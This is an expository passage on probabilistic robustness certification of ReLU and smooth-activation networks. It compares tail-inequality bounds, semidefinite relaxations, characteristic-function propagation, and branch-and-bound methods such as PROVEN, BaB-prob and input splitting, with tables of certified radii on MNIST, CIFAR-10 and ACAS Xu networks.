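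The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every positive input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1. For a fixed mean margin, the certified σ is inversely proportional to the bound on L, so it would be about a million times too small.

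*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a network's Lipschitz constant can be exponential in its depth. Some networks are that steep somewhere, so calculating the global constant more accurately would not help, even though noise around a typical input may never reach the steep part. For other networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is large only because it assumes that the layers' worst directions line up when they don't.

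Simpler norms make the overestimate worse. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) bounds each layer's constant by the Frobenius norm of its weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. For the toy network this gives L ≤ 2 instead of √2, which lowers the certified σ to 0.116. For a layer that copies 1,024 values unchanged, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is 32. The looseness does not affect that paper's result, that a finite network's output has sub-Gaussian tails when its input is Gaussian, because any finite constant is enough to prove it. The paper's inequality also contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no numerical certificate.

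A verifier can get a smaller Lipschitz constant by bounding the slope only within a region around the input, where many ReLUs stay on or stay off. It then has to account for noise that leaves the region. One way is to replace each point outside the region with the nearest point inside. If the region is convex, this never increases the distance between two points, so the concentration inequality applies to the modified margin, using that margin's mean and the region's constant. The verifier then adds the probability that the noise leaves the region to the resulting bound. This doesn't help in the toy network, because all four on-off patterns meet at the nominal input.

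In *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, Kůrková (2026) derives bounds on the probability that a small random perturbation changes a deep ReLU network's answer. The bounds depend on the number of inputs and the total number of units, both of which are known for any network.

### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

To prove that a network is safe throughout a confidence ellipsoid, Fazlyab and colleagues replace each ReLU with quadratic constraints. For a pre-activation h, the output y equals max(0, h) exactly when

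y ≥ h, y ≥ 0 and y² = hy.

The third condition requires y to be either 0 or h, and the first two select the larger. They also use a constraint on each pair of neurons:

(y_j − y_i)² ≤ (y_j − y_i)(h_j − h_i).

The constraint holds because two ReLU outputs differ by no more than their inputs do, and in the same direction. A straight-line relaxation treats each neuron separately and has no equivalent.

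The method multiplies each constraint by an adjustable number and adds the results, together with the condition that the input lies in the ellipsoid. If the total implies that the output lies in a second ellipsoid, then that ellipsoid contains every output that inputs in the first can produce. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization over matrices, finds the multipliers that give the smallest second ellipsoid. The proof succeeds if this ellipsoid lies entirely on the safe side.

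We can make the same kind of argument by hand for the toy network, whose two ReLU outputs we call y1 and y2. If the noise stays in a ball of radius r, then h2 is between −r and r. Since y2² = h2·y2, we have (h2 − y2)² = h2² − y2². A square can't be negative, so y2² ≤ h2² ≤ r² and y2 is at most r. Also, y1 ≥ 0, so the margin is at least 1 − r, which is the exact minimum over the ball.

This exact minimum still certifies only σ = 0.079, less than half the σ certified by the Lipschitz bound, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. For 784 inputs, the ball has radius 30.7σ, so if the margin falls at its steepest rate L out to the edge, the nominal margin must be at least 30.7Lσ. The Lipschitz inequality requires a mean margin of only 4.29Lσ. Semidefinite programs can also produce upper bounds on L, often much tighter than the product of norms, and this may be a better use for them when the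 noise is Gaussian.

The size of the computation is another obstacle. For an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the matrix in the program would have about 1,800 rows, and each of the 523,776 pairs of neurons would have its own multiplier. Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with two inputs, two outputs, random weights and a single hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. They computed ellipsoids at the 95% level, which allows a failure probability 500 times larger than 10⁻⁴. They also describe how to handle several layers, but Wang and Tsiotras judge that the method does not scale to medium-sized or large networks.

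### Following the whole distribution

Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, calculate the output's distribution instead of bounding its tail. They represent the distribution of a random variable X by its characteristic function,

φ_X(t) = E[exp(itX)],

where i is the square root of −1. This resembles the moment generating function in the Cramér-Chernoff method, but the imaginary exponent keeps exp(itX) at size 1, so the average always exists.

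It exists even for the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Hoeffding's and Chebyshev's inequalities do not apply to such noise. A method based on linear bounds could still use a bounded region and add the escape probability. But for two inputs with independent Cauchy noise and an escape probability of 10⁻⁴, the region would have to extend almost 13,000 times the noise's scale parameter in each direction.

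In a linear layer, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If those outputs are independent, its characteristic function is the product of theirs, after rescaling for the weights and a factor for the added constant. The ReLU step relies on the identity

2exp(it·max(0, x)) = 1 + exp(itx) + sgn(x)·(exp(itx) − 1),

where sgn(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Averaging both sides gives the characteristic function after the ReLU in terms of the one before it. The terms that contain sgn(x) become a Hilbert transform, a standard integral that a computer approximates with a finite sum. The method repeats these two steps for every layer, then converts the last characteristic function into the probability that the output is safe.

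The multiplication in the linear step requires independent neurons, and Wang and Tsiotras point out that the method assumes this within each layer. (Tsiotras co-wrote both papers.) Neurons are rarely independent after the first linear layer, because they share inputs. In the toy network, however, h1 and h2 are independent under independent Gaussian noise.

Assuming that neurons are independent can make a network look much safer than it is. Suppose two hidden neurons receive the same pre-activation h, and the margin is 1 − ½max(0, h) − ½max(0, h). If h is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.28, the failure probability is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Treating the two neurons as independent gives about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, because independent neurons would rarely both be large at once. The method would then wrongly certify that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, so the method is not sound in general.

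A joint characteristic function for all the neurons in a layer would preserve the dependence between them, but it needs a separate frequency variable for each neuron. Pilipovsky and colleagues use a grid of 10,000 frequencies for a single neuron, and at that resolution a layer of ten neurons would need 10⁴⁰ points. Following each neuron separately takes far less computation, which grows in proportion to the number of grid points.

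In a 2022 preprint, Pilipovsky and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random networks with two Cauchy inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and compared the results with 10,000 random trials. In one example, the method estimated a 23.6% probability of a safe output, compared with 27.9% in the trials. The average error was 2 to 3 percentage points on the finer grids, which took 4 to 19 seconds to run, and about 10 points on the coarser ones. Even the smallest average error, 2.1 points, is about 200 times larger than a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

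A finer calculation did not always reduce the error. When the spacing in the Hilbert transform fell from 0.5 to 0.1, with the other settings unchanged, the average error rose slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 points. The independence assumption probably accounts for part of the remaining error, since ten neurons that all depend on the same two inputs can't be independent. Pilipovsky and colleagues also attribute some error to the ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for every negative input. Its output distribution therefore has a jump at zero, where their numerical approximation is poor, and the resulting errors carry over into later layers.

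Their largest test, with two Gaussian inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons, took about 15 seconds. For the individual neurons they plot, the calculated distributions closely match those from random trials. This comparison does not test the tail well, because an event with probability 10⁻⁴ would occur only about once in 10,000 trials.

A certificate requires a bound on the calculation's error. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the output's cumulative distribution function, the probability that the output is at most a given value. It assumes that the input's density is bounded, piecewise continuous and zero outside a bounded region. If the output is the margin, the upper bound at zero limits the failure probability without a tail inequality.

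## What the method has certified, and where tightness is lost

In 2019, Weng and colleagues published the first certified radii from linear bounds and Hoeffding's inequality. Allowing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ raised the certified radius by 2% to 250%, depending on the network. For the deeper networks, allowing a much higher failure probability raised the radius almost no further.

### The 2019 measurements

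Weng and colleagues computed a worst-case radius and a probabilistic radius for each image. For the worst-case radius, they used CROWN on fully connected networks and CNN-Cert on convolutional ones. For the probabilistic radius, they kept the same kind of linear bounds, replaced the worst-case deduction with the one from Hoeffding's inequality, and used binary search to find the largest ε that gave a 99.99% guarantee.

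The table gives some of the averages over 10 random test images for each fully connected network and 100 for each convolutional network. A 4 × 1,024 network has four layers of 1,024 neurons. Pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, so a radius of 0.01 is 1% of the brightness range.

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
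| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 11% |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.0457 | 0.0637 | 39% |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.131 | 250% |
| MNIST, residual network with 3 blocks, ReLU | 0.0175 | 0.0183 | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 7-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.0725 | 0.0737 | 2% |

Even a small increase in the radius can matter. Rounding brightness to one of 256 levels changes a pixel by up to 0.00196. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the average worst-case radius is just below this amount and the average 99.99% radius is just above it.

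Averages over ten images are imprecise, however. Weng and colleagues checked this by drawing 100 random samples of images for several networks. For a 3 × 1,024 MNIST network with tanh activation, the increase was 21% in the main results but averaged 15% over repeated samples of 100 images. For the ReLU network of the same size, the figures were 47% and 45%.

The TinyImageNet result needs more caution. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, so a certificate there would suggest the method can handle harder problems than recognising digits. But Boopathy and colleagues certified a worst-case radius of only 0.0003 for their own seven-layer TinyImageNet network, about 240 times smaller than the 0.0725 in the table. The two networks may differ in training or design, but Weng and colleagues don't explain why the two figures are so far apart.

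### Which noise the radii describe

Weng and colleagues write that the noise on each pixel stays within the worst-case radius, but this can't be meant literally. The worst-case certificate already proves that no input within that radius changes the answer, so the failure probability would be zero. They do not correct the description in the appendix.

Their formula, however, uses the same ε for the noise and for the region where the linear bounds hold. In their conference slides, Weng and colleagues also give the noise distribution a radius of ε. The noise can therefore probably reach ±ε at each radius the search tries, which would mean a certified radius of 0.0556 covers noise of up to 0.0556 per pixel.

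The Gaussian results have a similar problem. The slides report increases of up to 5.4 times for standard networks and 7 times for networks trained against attacks, both under Gaussian noise. The stated standard deviation is at most a third of the worst-case radius. If it instead grows with the radius being tested, the calculation ignores noise that leaves the region, which happens in about 88% of draws when the noise on MNIST pixels is independent. If it stays fixed, the larger region does not show that the network tolerates more noise. Neither increase is proven under either reading. For bounded noise, the largest increase is 3.5 times, the figure Weng and colleagues give in the published abstract.

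The certificates also assume that nothing clips the noisy pixels to the valid range. The black background pixels of an MNIST image have value −0.5, so symmetric noise pushes about half of them below that value. Clipping these to −0.5 leaves only the upward changes, so the background noise no longer has mean zero and the certificate does not apply as it stands.

### Why allowing more failures barely helps

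Weng and colleagues also computed radii for much weaker guarantees, down to a 5% probability that the correct class keeps the higher score. These guarantees have little practical use, but they help show what limits the method.

Hoeffding's inequality certifies a radius if

μ ≥ k · ε‖A_L‖₂, where k = √(2 ln(1/δ)).

Here μ is the lower function's value at the nominal input and δ is the allowed failure probability. Weakening the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% reduces k from 4.29 to 0.32, so the deduction for noise becomes 13 times smaller. The next table shows how the certified radius changes. The toy network uses slope 0 for its lower line.

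| Guaranteed probability | k | Toy network | MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | MNIST, 4 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 4.29 | 0.140 | 0.0556 | 0.01288 |
| 75% | 1.67 | 0.171 | 0.0576 | 0.01293 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.179 | 0.0578 | 0.01294 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.186 | 0.0580 | 0.01295 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.194 | 0.0582 | 0.01295 |

For the four-layer network, the radius grows by only 0.5% over the whole column, even though most of the noise deduction is removed. The radius is therefore limited by μ, which falls as ε grows because the verifier's linear bounds have to cover wider ranges. Once μ reaches zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives no certificate.

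In the toy network, μ reaches zero at ε = 0.2. The true margin at the nominal input is still 1, so the fall in μ comes entirely from the relaxation.

If the noise is symmetric, a better tail inequality can't extend useful certificates from these linear bounds past the radius at which μ reaches zero. The lower function is equally likely to be above or below μ, so when μ is zero or negative, the function is positive at most half the time. Even using its exact distribution would then give a guarantee of at most 50%.

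The Gaussian results give this ceiling for several real networks. Under Gaussian noise, the lower function is positive with probability 50% when μ = 0, whatever the standard deviation, so the radius listed for a 50% guarantee is the ceiling. For the two-layer ReLU convolutional network, the ceiling is 0.0726, compared with a 99.99% radius of 0.0637 for bounded noise. A perfect tail inequality could therefore increase the certified radius by at most 14%. The limit is 3% for the residual network and less than 0.1% for the TinyImageNet network.

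### Separating the two losses

The toy network is small enough that we can separate the tightness lost in the relaxation from the tightness lost in the tail inequality. The table gives the largest radius for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ under two kinds of noise.

| Calculation for the toy network | Uniform noise | Two-valued noise (±ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound with Hoeffding | 0.140 | 0.140 |
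| Linear bound with its exact distribution | 0.165 | 0.147 |
| Ceiling, where μ = 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| True limit | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The relaxation causes most of the loss in tightness under both uniform and two-valued noise. Under uniform noise, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact distribution of the lower function raises the radius by 18%. The true limit is still about three times higher, and the relaxation causes that remaining difference. Under two-valued noise, using the exact distribution raises the radius by only 5%, and the true limit is about 1.9 times higher.

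The toy network's worst-case certificate is exact because the most harmful input puts h2 at the upper end of its range, where the chord has no error. The probabilistic guarantee depends on where random noise puts h2, which is almost always near the middle of the range, where the chord is least accurate. At ε = 0.2, for example, h2 ranges from −2 to 2 but has a standard deviation of only 0.115 under uniform noise, and near zero the chord is too high by almost 1.

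Real networks seem to lose tightness in similar proportions. In the random-noise test on the two-layer ReLU convolutional network, the classification of 85% of the images stayed the same through up to 300,000 draws of uniform noise at radius 0.20. An image with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would almost certainly have been misclassified in at least one draw, so the true limit for most images is probably above 0.20. The average ceiling is 0.0726, so the relaxation loses at least a factor of about 2.8 for a typical image, while the tail inequality loses at most a factor of 1.14.

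For very small networks, we can compare the probabilistic certificate with the exact worst-case radius. Weng and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.049 at 99.99% for a digit network with two layers of 20 neurons, and only 0.053 at 5%. In the earlier Fast-Lin experiments, the exact worst-case radius for a network of this size averaged 0.078. The images were different, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that noise well beyond PROVEN's certified radius often can't change the classification, and that even accepting a 95% failure probability does not make up for the looseness of the relaxation.

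Wang and Tsiotras, who re-tested PROVEN in 2025, prove that in a region with no unstable neurons, the lower and upper bounds on the probability both equal the true value, provided the verifier computes the probabilities of the linear functions exactly.

### Better lines help more than in the worst case

If the relaxation is the main limit, better lines should increase the probabilistic radius considerably. The comparison between Fast-Lin and CROWN supports this. On the 2 × 1,024 MNIST network, switching from Fast-Lin's lines to CROWN's raised the worst-case radius by 9% but the 99.99% radius by 56%. On the 4 × 1,024 network, the increases were 21% and 58%.

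The first layer shows why. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is h₀ at the nominal input and can move by at most r in either direction. If the neuron is unstable, the chord at h₀ is too high by

(r − |h₀|)/2.

At h₀, Fast-Lin's lower line is below the ReLU by |h₀|(r − |h₀|)/(2r). CROWN's lower line has no error there. In the first layer, h₀ is the midpoint of the range, so CROWN uses slope 1 when h₀ is positive and slope 0 when it is negative, and either line meets the ReLU at h₀. The errors at h₀, weighted by the neurons' coefficients, determine how far μ falls below the true margin. CROWN removes about half the sources of error at the nominal input, where accuracy matters most for a bound on random noise.

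This does not help the toy network, where CROWN certifies a smaller radius than Fast-Lin. Both of its pre-activations are zero at the nominal input, so every allowed lower slope is exact there.

### The effect of depth

Weng and colleagues compared MNIST networks with two, three and four layers of 1,024 neurons. The table gives the increase from the worst-case radius to the 99.99% radius.

| Layers | ReLU, Fast-Lin lines | ReLU, CROWN lines | tanh | Sigmoid | Arctan |
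|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 76% | 31% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 47% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 9% | 22% | 14% |

The increase shrinks with depth in every column except sigmoid, where the differences are so small that the choice of ten images could explain them. It also shrinks with width, at least in the deeper networks. With CROWN's lines, the increase was about the same for two-layer networks with 20 and 1,024 neurons per layer (79% and 76%), but for three-layer networks of those widths it was 71% and 47%.

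A larger noise radius reduces μ in several ways. While r is below |h₀|, a first-layer neuron is stable, so it causes no error. Once r passes |h₀|, the neuron becomes unstable and its chord error grows with r. For example, if h₀ = 1 and r = 10ε, the chord error is zero up to ε = 0.1, 0.1 at ε = 0.12 and 0.5 at ε = 0.2. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, a larger ε increases the error at neurons that are already unstable and also makes more neurons unstable.

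In later layers, the errors of the earlier lines also widen the ranges, so the ranges can grow faster than ε. As a result, μ falls more and more steeply as ε increases. In the toy network, weakening the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% increases the radius by 39%. In the MNIST networks with CROWN's lines, the same change increases the radius by 4.6% with two layers, 2.2% with three and 0.5% with four.

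Weng and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller in deeper networks because the linear bounds become looser and the variance increases. Weakening the guarantee had little effect, which points mainly to looser bounds. If the variance of the lower function were the main limit, reducing its deduction by a factor of 13 would have increased the radius much more.

The worst-case results from Boopathy and colleagues are consistent with this. For a two-layer digit network with 20 neurons per layer, CNN-Cert certified a radius of 0.037, while the exact radius was 0.083. For a four-layer convolutional network, it certified 0.049, while the smallest harmful changes that attacks found averaged 0.149, about three times larger. For a seven-layer network, it certified 0.0079, and the attack average was 0.190, about 24 times larger. Both depth and the seven-layer network's two max-pooling layers, which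 are hard to bound tightly, contribute to this wider gap.

### Why some smooth networks gained most

Among the networks with standard training, two-layer convolutional networks with smooth activations had the largest increases. With bounded noise at the 99.99% level, the increase was 3.5 times for arctan, 3.0 for tanh and 2.0 for sigmoid, compared with 1.4 for ReLU. A smooth activation alone does not guarantee a large increase, since the fully connected tanh and arctan networks gained much less than the ReLU network with CROWN's lines.

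A likely explanation is that convolutional neurons have narrow ranges, over which smooth activations are almost linear. A neuron in the first convolutional layer depends on only a few pixels, whereas a fully connected one depends on all 784. Fewer inputs usually mean a smaller total weight and so a narrower range.

For tanh over a short range from −r to r, the upper line is too high at zero by about r³/12. At r = 0.2 this error is 0.0007, compared with 0.1 for the chord above a ReLU. Halving the range reduces the tanh error by a factor of about eight but halves the ReLU error, because a ReLU has the same sharp bend at every scale. CNN-Cert's tighter lines for smooth activations may also have helped, since the fully connected networks used the lines of Zhang and colleagues instead.

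The reported ceilings fit this explanation. For the two-layer arctan network, μ reaches zero at an average radius of 0.241, 84% above the 99.99% radius of 0.131. The tail inequality therefore matters much more here than in a deep ReLU network.

We can estimate how much a better tail inequality would help. For uniform noise, the correct sub-Gaussian constant reduces k at the 99.99% level from 4.29 to 2.48, the value that gives a guarantee of about 95% under Hoeffding's inequality. The new radius must therefore lie between the reported radii for 99.99% and 75%. For the arctan network these are 0.131 and 0.189, so the increase could be substantial. For the 4 × 1,024 ReLU network they are 0.01288 and 0.01293, so the better inequality would make almost no difference.

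The advantage of smooth activations shrinks with another layer. In three-layer convolutional networks, the increase was 1.9 times for arctan and 1.8 times for both tanh and sigmoid. The second hidden layer combines the outputs of many earlier neurons, and its bounds must include their errors, so its ranges are probably much wider.

### Networks trained against attacks

Weng and colleagues also certified convolutional MNIST networks trained on attacked images. The table compares them with networks of the same design that were trained in the standard way.

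| Network | Standard, worst case | Standard, 99.99% | Robust, worst case | Robust, 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer, ReLU | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.114 |
| 3-layer, ReLU | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| 2-layer, tanh | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.128 | 0.375 |
| 3-layer, tanh | 0.033 | 0.059 | 0.206 | 0.241 |

Robust training increased every radius in the table. In all four designs, the worst-case radius after robust training is larger than the 99.99% radius after standard training. For these networks, robust training therefore increased the certified radius more than accepting a small failure probability did. The worst-case guarantee also covers deliberate attacks within that radius.

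Allowing a small failure probability increased the certified radius proportionally less after robust training than after standard training. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the three-layer tanh network's radius rose by 77% after standard training but by only 17% after robust training, and both ReLU networks showed the same pattern. When the worst-case radius is larger, the verifier already computes its linear bounds over a wider input region, so the radius may have less room to grow before μ reaches zero. For the robustly trained two-layer ReLU network, the ceiling of 0.128 is only 12% above the 99.99% radius.

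The two-layer tanh network is an exception. Its radius nearly triples, from 0.128 to 0.375, and μ does not reach zero until the radius averages 1.44. This ceiling exceeds the brightness range's full width of 1. At the 5% level the certified radius is 1.27, so the noise could turn a black pixel into a value well beyond white. The mathematics still applies to such inputs, but they are not valid images.

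## Tightening the bounds by splitting and by narrower ranges

Most of the looseness in PROVEN's bounds comes from the chord above each unstable ReLU, and a verifier can remove much of it in two ways. It can split a ReLU into its two linear cases, which need no chord. It can also draw the chord over a narrower range and add to the bound on the misclassification probability the small probability that the neuron leaves that range.

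### One split by hand

In the toy network, g = 1 + max(0, h1) − max(0, h2), the chord above max(0, h2) lowers the bound by 5ε at the nominal input. Treating the two signs of h2 separately removes the chord:

- If h2 is negative, max(0, h2) is 0 and the margin is at least 1, so the rival cannot win.
- If h2 is zero or positive, max(0, h2) equals h2 and the margin is at least 1 − h2.

The rival can therefore win only if h2 exceeds 1. The coefficients of h2 have Euclidean length 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is 10⁻⁴ at ε = 0.233. Without the split, the same inequality certified only ε = 0.140, and no tail inequality could have certified ε = 0.2.

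The gain is larger for Gaussian noise. The bound on the probability that h2 exceeds 1 is 10⁻⁴ at σ = 0.27, close to the true limit of 0.28. Linear bounds on a ball certified σ = 0.12. Neither case uses a chord, so the bounds hold for every input and there is no escape probability to add.

Splitting h1 instead would not help, because the chord above max(0, h2) would remain in both cases and the lower function would still reach zero at the nominal input when ε = 0.2. A method that splits neurons automatically therefore needs a good way to choose which ones to split.

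### BaB-prob

Wang and Tsiotras automate this procedure in BaB-prob. The name refers to branch and bound, a general technique that divides a problem into cases, bounds each one, and divides further where the bounds are too loose. Worst-case verifiers already split neurons in this way, and BaB-prob extends the idea to probabilities. To decide whether the margin is positive with probability at least η, it works as follows:

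1. Compute linear bounds on the margin over the whole region, and use them to bound the probability of a positive margin from below and above.
2. Stop if the lower bound is at least η, which proves the statement, or if the upper bound is below η, which disproves it.
3. Otherwise, take the case with the widest gap between its two bounds and choose an unstable neuron in it. Split the case in two, according to whether the neuron's pre-activation is negative or not.
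4. Recompute the linear bounds in both new cases, where the chosen neuron is now linear.
5. For each new case, bound the probability that the noisy input belongs to the case and has a positive margin. Add up the bounds over all current cases and return to step 2.

Step 1 is essentially PROVEN's calculation, so BaB-prob starts from PROVEN's answer and improves it.

Step 5 needs a joint probability. Suppose a case requires neuron a to be nonnegative and neuron b to be negative. The verifier has linear functions below and above the margin and both pre-activations, which we can mark with L and U. Then

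P(g_L > 0, a_L ≥ 0, b_U < 0) ≤ P(g > 0, a ≥ 0, b < 0) ≤ P(g_U > 0, a_U ≥ 0, b_L < 0).

The linear functions guarantee that all three conditions hold in the left expression, whereas in the right expression they only do not rule this out. Both outer expressions involve only linear functions of the input.

BaB-prob is sound because every noisy input belongs to exactly one case, so the true probability lies between the sum of the cases' lower bounds and the sum of their upper bounds. It is complete for ReLU networks because a network has finitely many ReLUs, so enough splitting leaves no unstable neurons in any case. The lower and upper linear functions in each case then coincide, and so do the two probability bounds.

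For the toy network, this takes two splits. With exact probabilities and uniform noise, splitting h2 certifies a radius of about 0.47, and splitting h1 as well reaches the true limit of 0.49. A layer of 1,024 unstable neurons could need up to 2¹⁰²⁴ cases, so the method, though complete, is practical only when a few well-chosen splits are enough.

### Choosing which neuron to split

A first-layer pre-activation is linear in the input, so the verifier can describe the two cases of a split exactly. For a deeper neuron that depends on unstable ReLUs, the lower and upper linear functions differ. For some inputs the lower function is negative and the upper one is not, so the verifier cannot determine which case those inputs belong to.

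Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of these inputs the neuron's uncertainty level. It measures how much ambiguity a split could introduce, and the verifier can calculate it from linear functions it already has.

They propose two rules for choosing which neuron to split. BaB-prob-ordered splits all the unstable neurons in one layer before moving to the next, so the uncertainty level is always zero. But it may use many splits on neurons that hardly affect the margin. BaB+BaBSR-prob ranks neurons by an existing score that estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on the margin. It then splits the highest-ranked neuron whose uncertainty level is at most a threshold (0.01 in the tests).

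In the toy network, both neurons have uncertainty level zero, so the ordered rule gives no basis for choosing h2 over h1. A score based on expected improvement would rank h2 higher because its chord causes the loss.

The ordered rule generally needed fewer splits than the score-based rule on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, the score-based rule needed up to a hundred times fewer.

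### Sampling the joint probabilities

A case with 20 split neurons has 21 linear conditions, including the one on the margin. Under Gaussian noise, the 21 linear functions are jointly Gaussian, but finding the probability that all the conditions hold requires slow numerical integration. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate each joint probability from 100,000 random samples.

Bernstein's inequality gives the statistical confidence of the final answer, which exceeded 1 − 10⁻⁴ on more than 99.5% of the problems that BaB-prob solved. To reach this confidence, an estimate has to exceed the required 95% by about 0.3 percentage points if a single case accounts for nearly all the probability, and by about 1.3 points if the probability is spread over many small cases, because the errors add up.

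This confidence is approximate because the formula requires the true probabilities of the cases, and Wang and Tsiotras use estimates instead. The formula also assumes a single check, but the algorithm checks after every split and stops when the result is good enough. So BaB-prob is sound in theory, but the program they tested is only "probably sound". Sampling the network directly can also give that kind of guarantee.

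An analytical version uses the fact that if g_L is negative and h is nonnegative, then g_L − βh is negative for every β ≥ 0. A verifier can apply Hoeffding's inequality to g_L − βh, which is also linear in the input, and choose the β that gives the smallest bound. Adding these bounds over many cases does not loosen the result much. For example, sharing an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ equally among 1,000 cases raises Hoeffding's factor from 4.29 to 5.68.

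### How much splitting helped

Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with PROVEN, which they re-implemented because its code is not public, and with the input-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues. They first tested the methods on 60 tiny networks with random weights, using extensive sampling to get reference answers. BaB-prob and input splitting matched the reference answers for all 60. PROVEN proved 9 of the 49 true statements and disproved none of the 11 false ones.

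For the larger tests, they trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and chose 30 correctly classified training images for each. Each method had 120 seconds per image to determine whether the correct class scores higher than one randomly chosen other class with probability at least 95%. The table gives the share of cases that each method resolved, whether the answer was yes or no. The first number in a network's name is the number of neurons or channels per layer, and the second is the number of hidden layers.

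| Network | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP-256-2 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, MLP-256-10 | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| MNIST, MLP-1024-10 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, Conv-32-2 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP-1024-10 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-32-4 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

The improvement over PROVEN is large in every row but takes much more computation. PROVEN took at most 0.05 seconds per image on average. On the MNIST MLP-1024-10 network, the ordered version of BaB-prob averaged 65 seconds per image, including those that timed out. The semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem.

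The Gaussian noise in these tests is faint. For MNIST, a ball of radius 0.02 contains 99.7% of it, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel if all 784 pixels have equal variance. For CIFAR-10, the ball has radius 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0002. The 0.3% of noise outside the ball can change a certified probability by at most 0.3 percentage points. This matters little for a 95% guarantee, but it is 30 times an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

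The 95% requirement also makes sampling easy, whereas at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, 100,000 samples would contain only about ten failures. The tests therefore do not show how well BaB-prob would work at the level originally targeted with PROVEN.

### Splitting the input instead

Boetius and colleagues divide the input region into boxes instead of splitting neurons. For each box, they use linear bounds to find the range of the margin. If the margin is positive throughout the box, they add the box's probability to the lower bound on the probability of a correct answer. If it is negative throughout, they subtract the box's probability from the upper bound. Otherwise, they cut the box in two and repeat the check on each half, taking the most probable boxes first.

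This method needs neither a tail inequality nor random samples. If the noise is independent across inputs, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which are easy to calculate. For correlated Gaussian noise, the verifier adds a linear layer before the network to turn independent noise into correlated noise. The bounds are sound except for floating-point rounding errors, which the method does not yet account for.

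Boetius and colleagues also prove completeness under mild conditions. The probability that the margin equals zero must be zero, the true answer must not equal the required limit, and the algorithm must keep cutting along every input dimension. The boxes then shrink, their linear bounds tighten, and the total probability of the undecided boxes tends to zero.

The method works well with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, have five inputs each. On one set of robustness questions about these networks, the verifier by Boetius and colleagues took an average of 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier verifier, SpaceScanner. In the tests by Wang and Tsiotras, input splitting answered 92% of the ACAS Xu questions, while BaB-prob answered 48% and PROVEN 10%. Halving the ranges of all five inputs produces only 32 boxes, and it also halves the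 ranges of all the first-layer neurons.

With many inputs, the number of boxes becomes unmanageable. In the toy network, halving one input's range narrows the range of h2 by only 0.5%. Halving the ranges of all 100 inputs would create 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, and at ε = 0.2 more than 30% of the probability would still be in boxes that contain harmful inputs. Splitting once on h2 instead certifies the radius ε = 0.2.

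Li and colleagues reduce the number of boxes by placing the cuts more carefully. They sample inputs from the undecided box with the highest probability and mostly keep those with outputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They then fit a regression tree, a model that divides a region with successive cuts along single inputs. The cuts tend to follow the boundary, so large areas away from it can stay whole. They use CROWN to check each resulting box, which they call a probabilistic hull. The samples only determine where to cut, so they do not weaken the guarantee.

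They tested nine ACAS Xu networks on a safety rule and computed lower and upper bounds on the probability that each network follows it. The gap between the bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, and each network took between 47 and 386 seconds. ProbStar, a method that tracks sets of inputs through the network's linear pieces, had gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and took 145 to 747 seconds. ProbStar's upper bounds were at least as tight on all nine networks, so the narrower gaps came from the lower bounds. Plain branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side, did not finish any of the nine within two hours.

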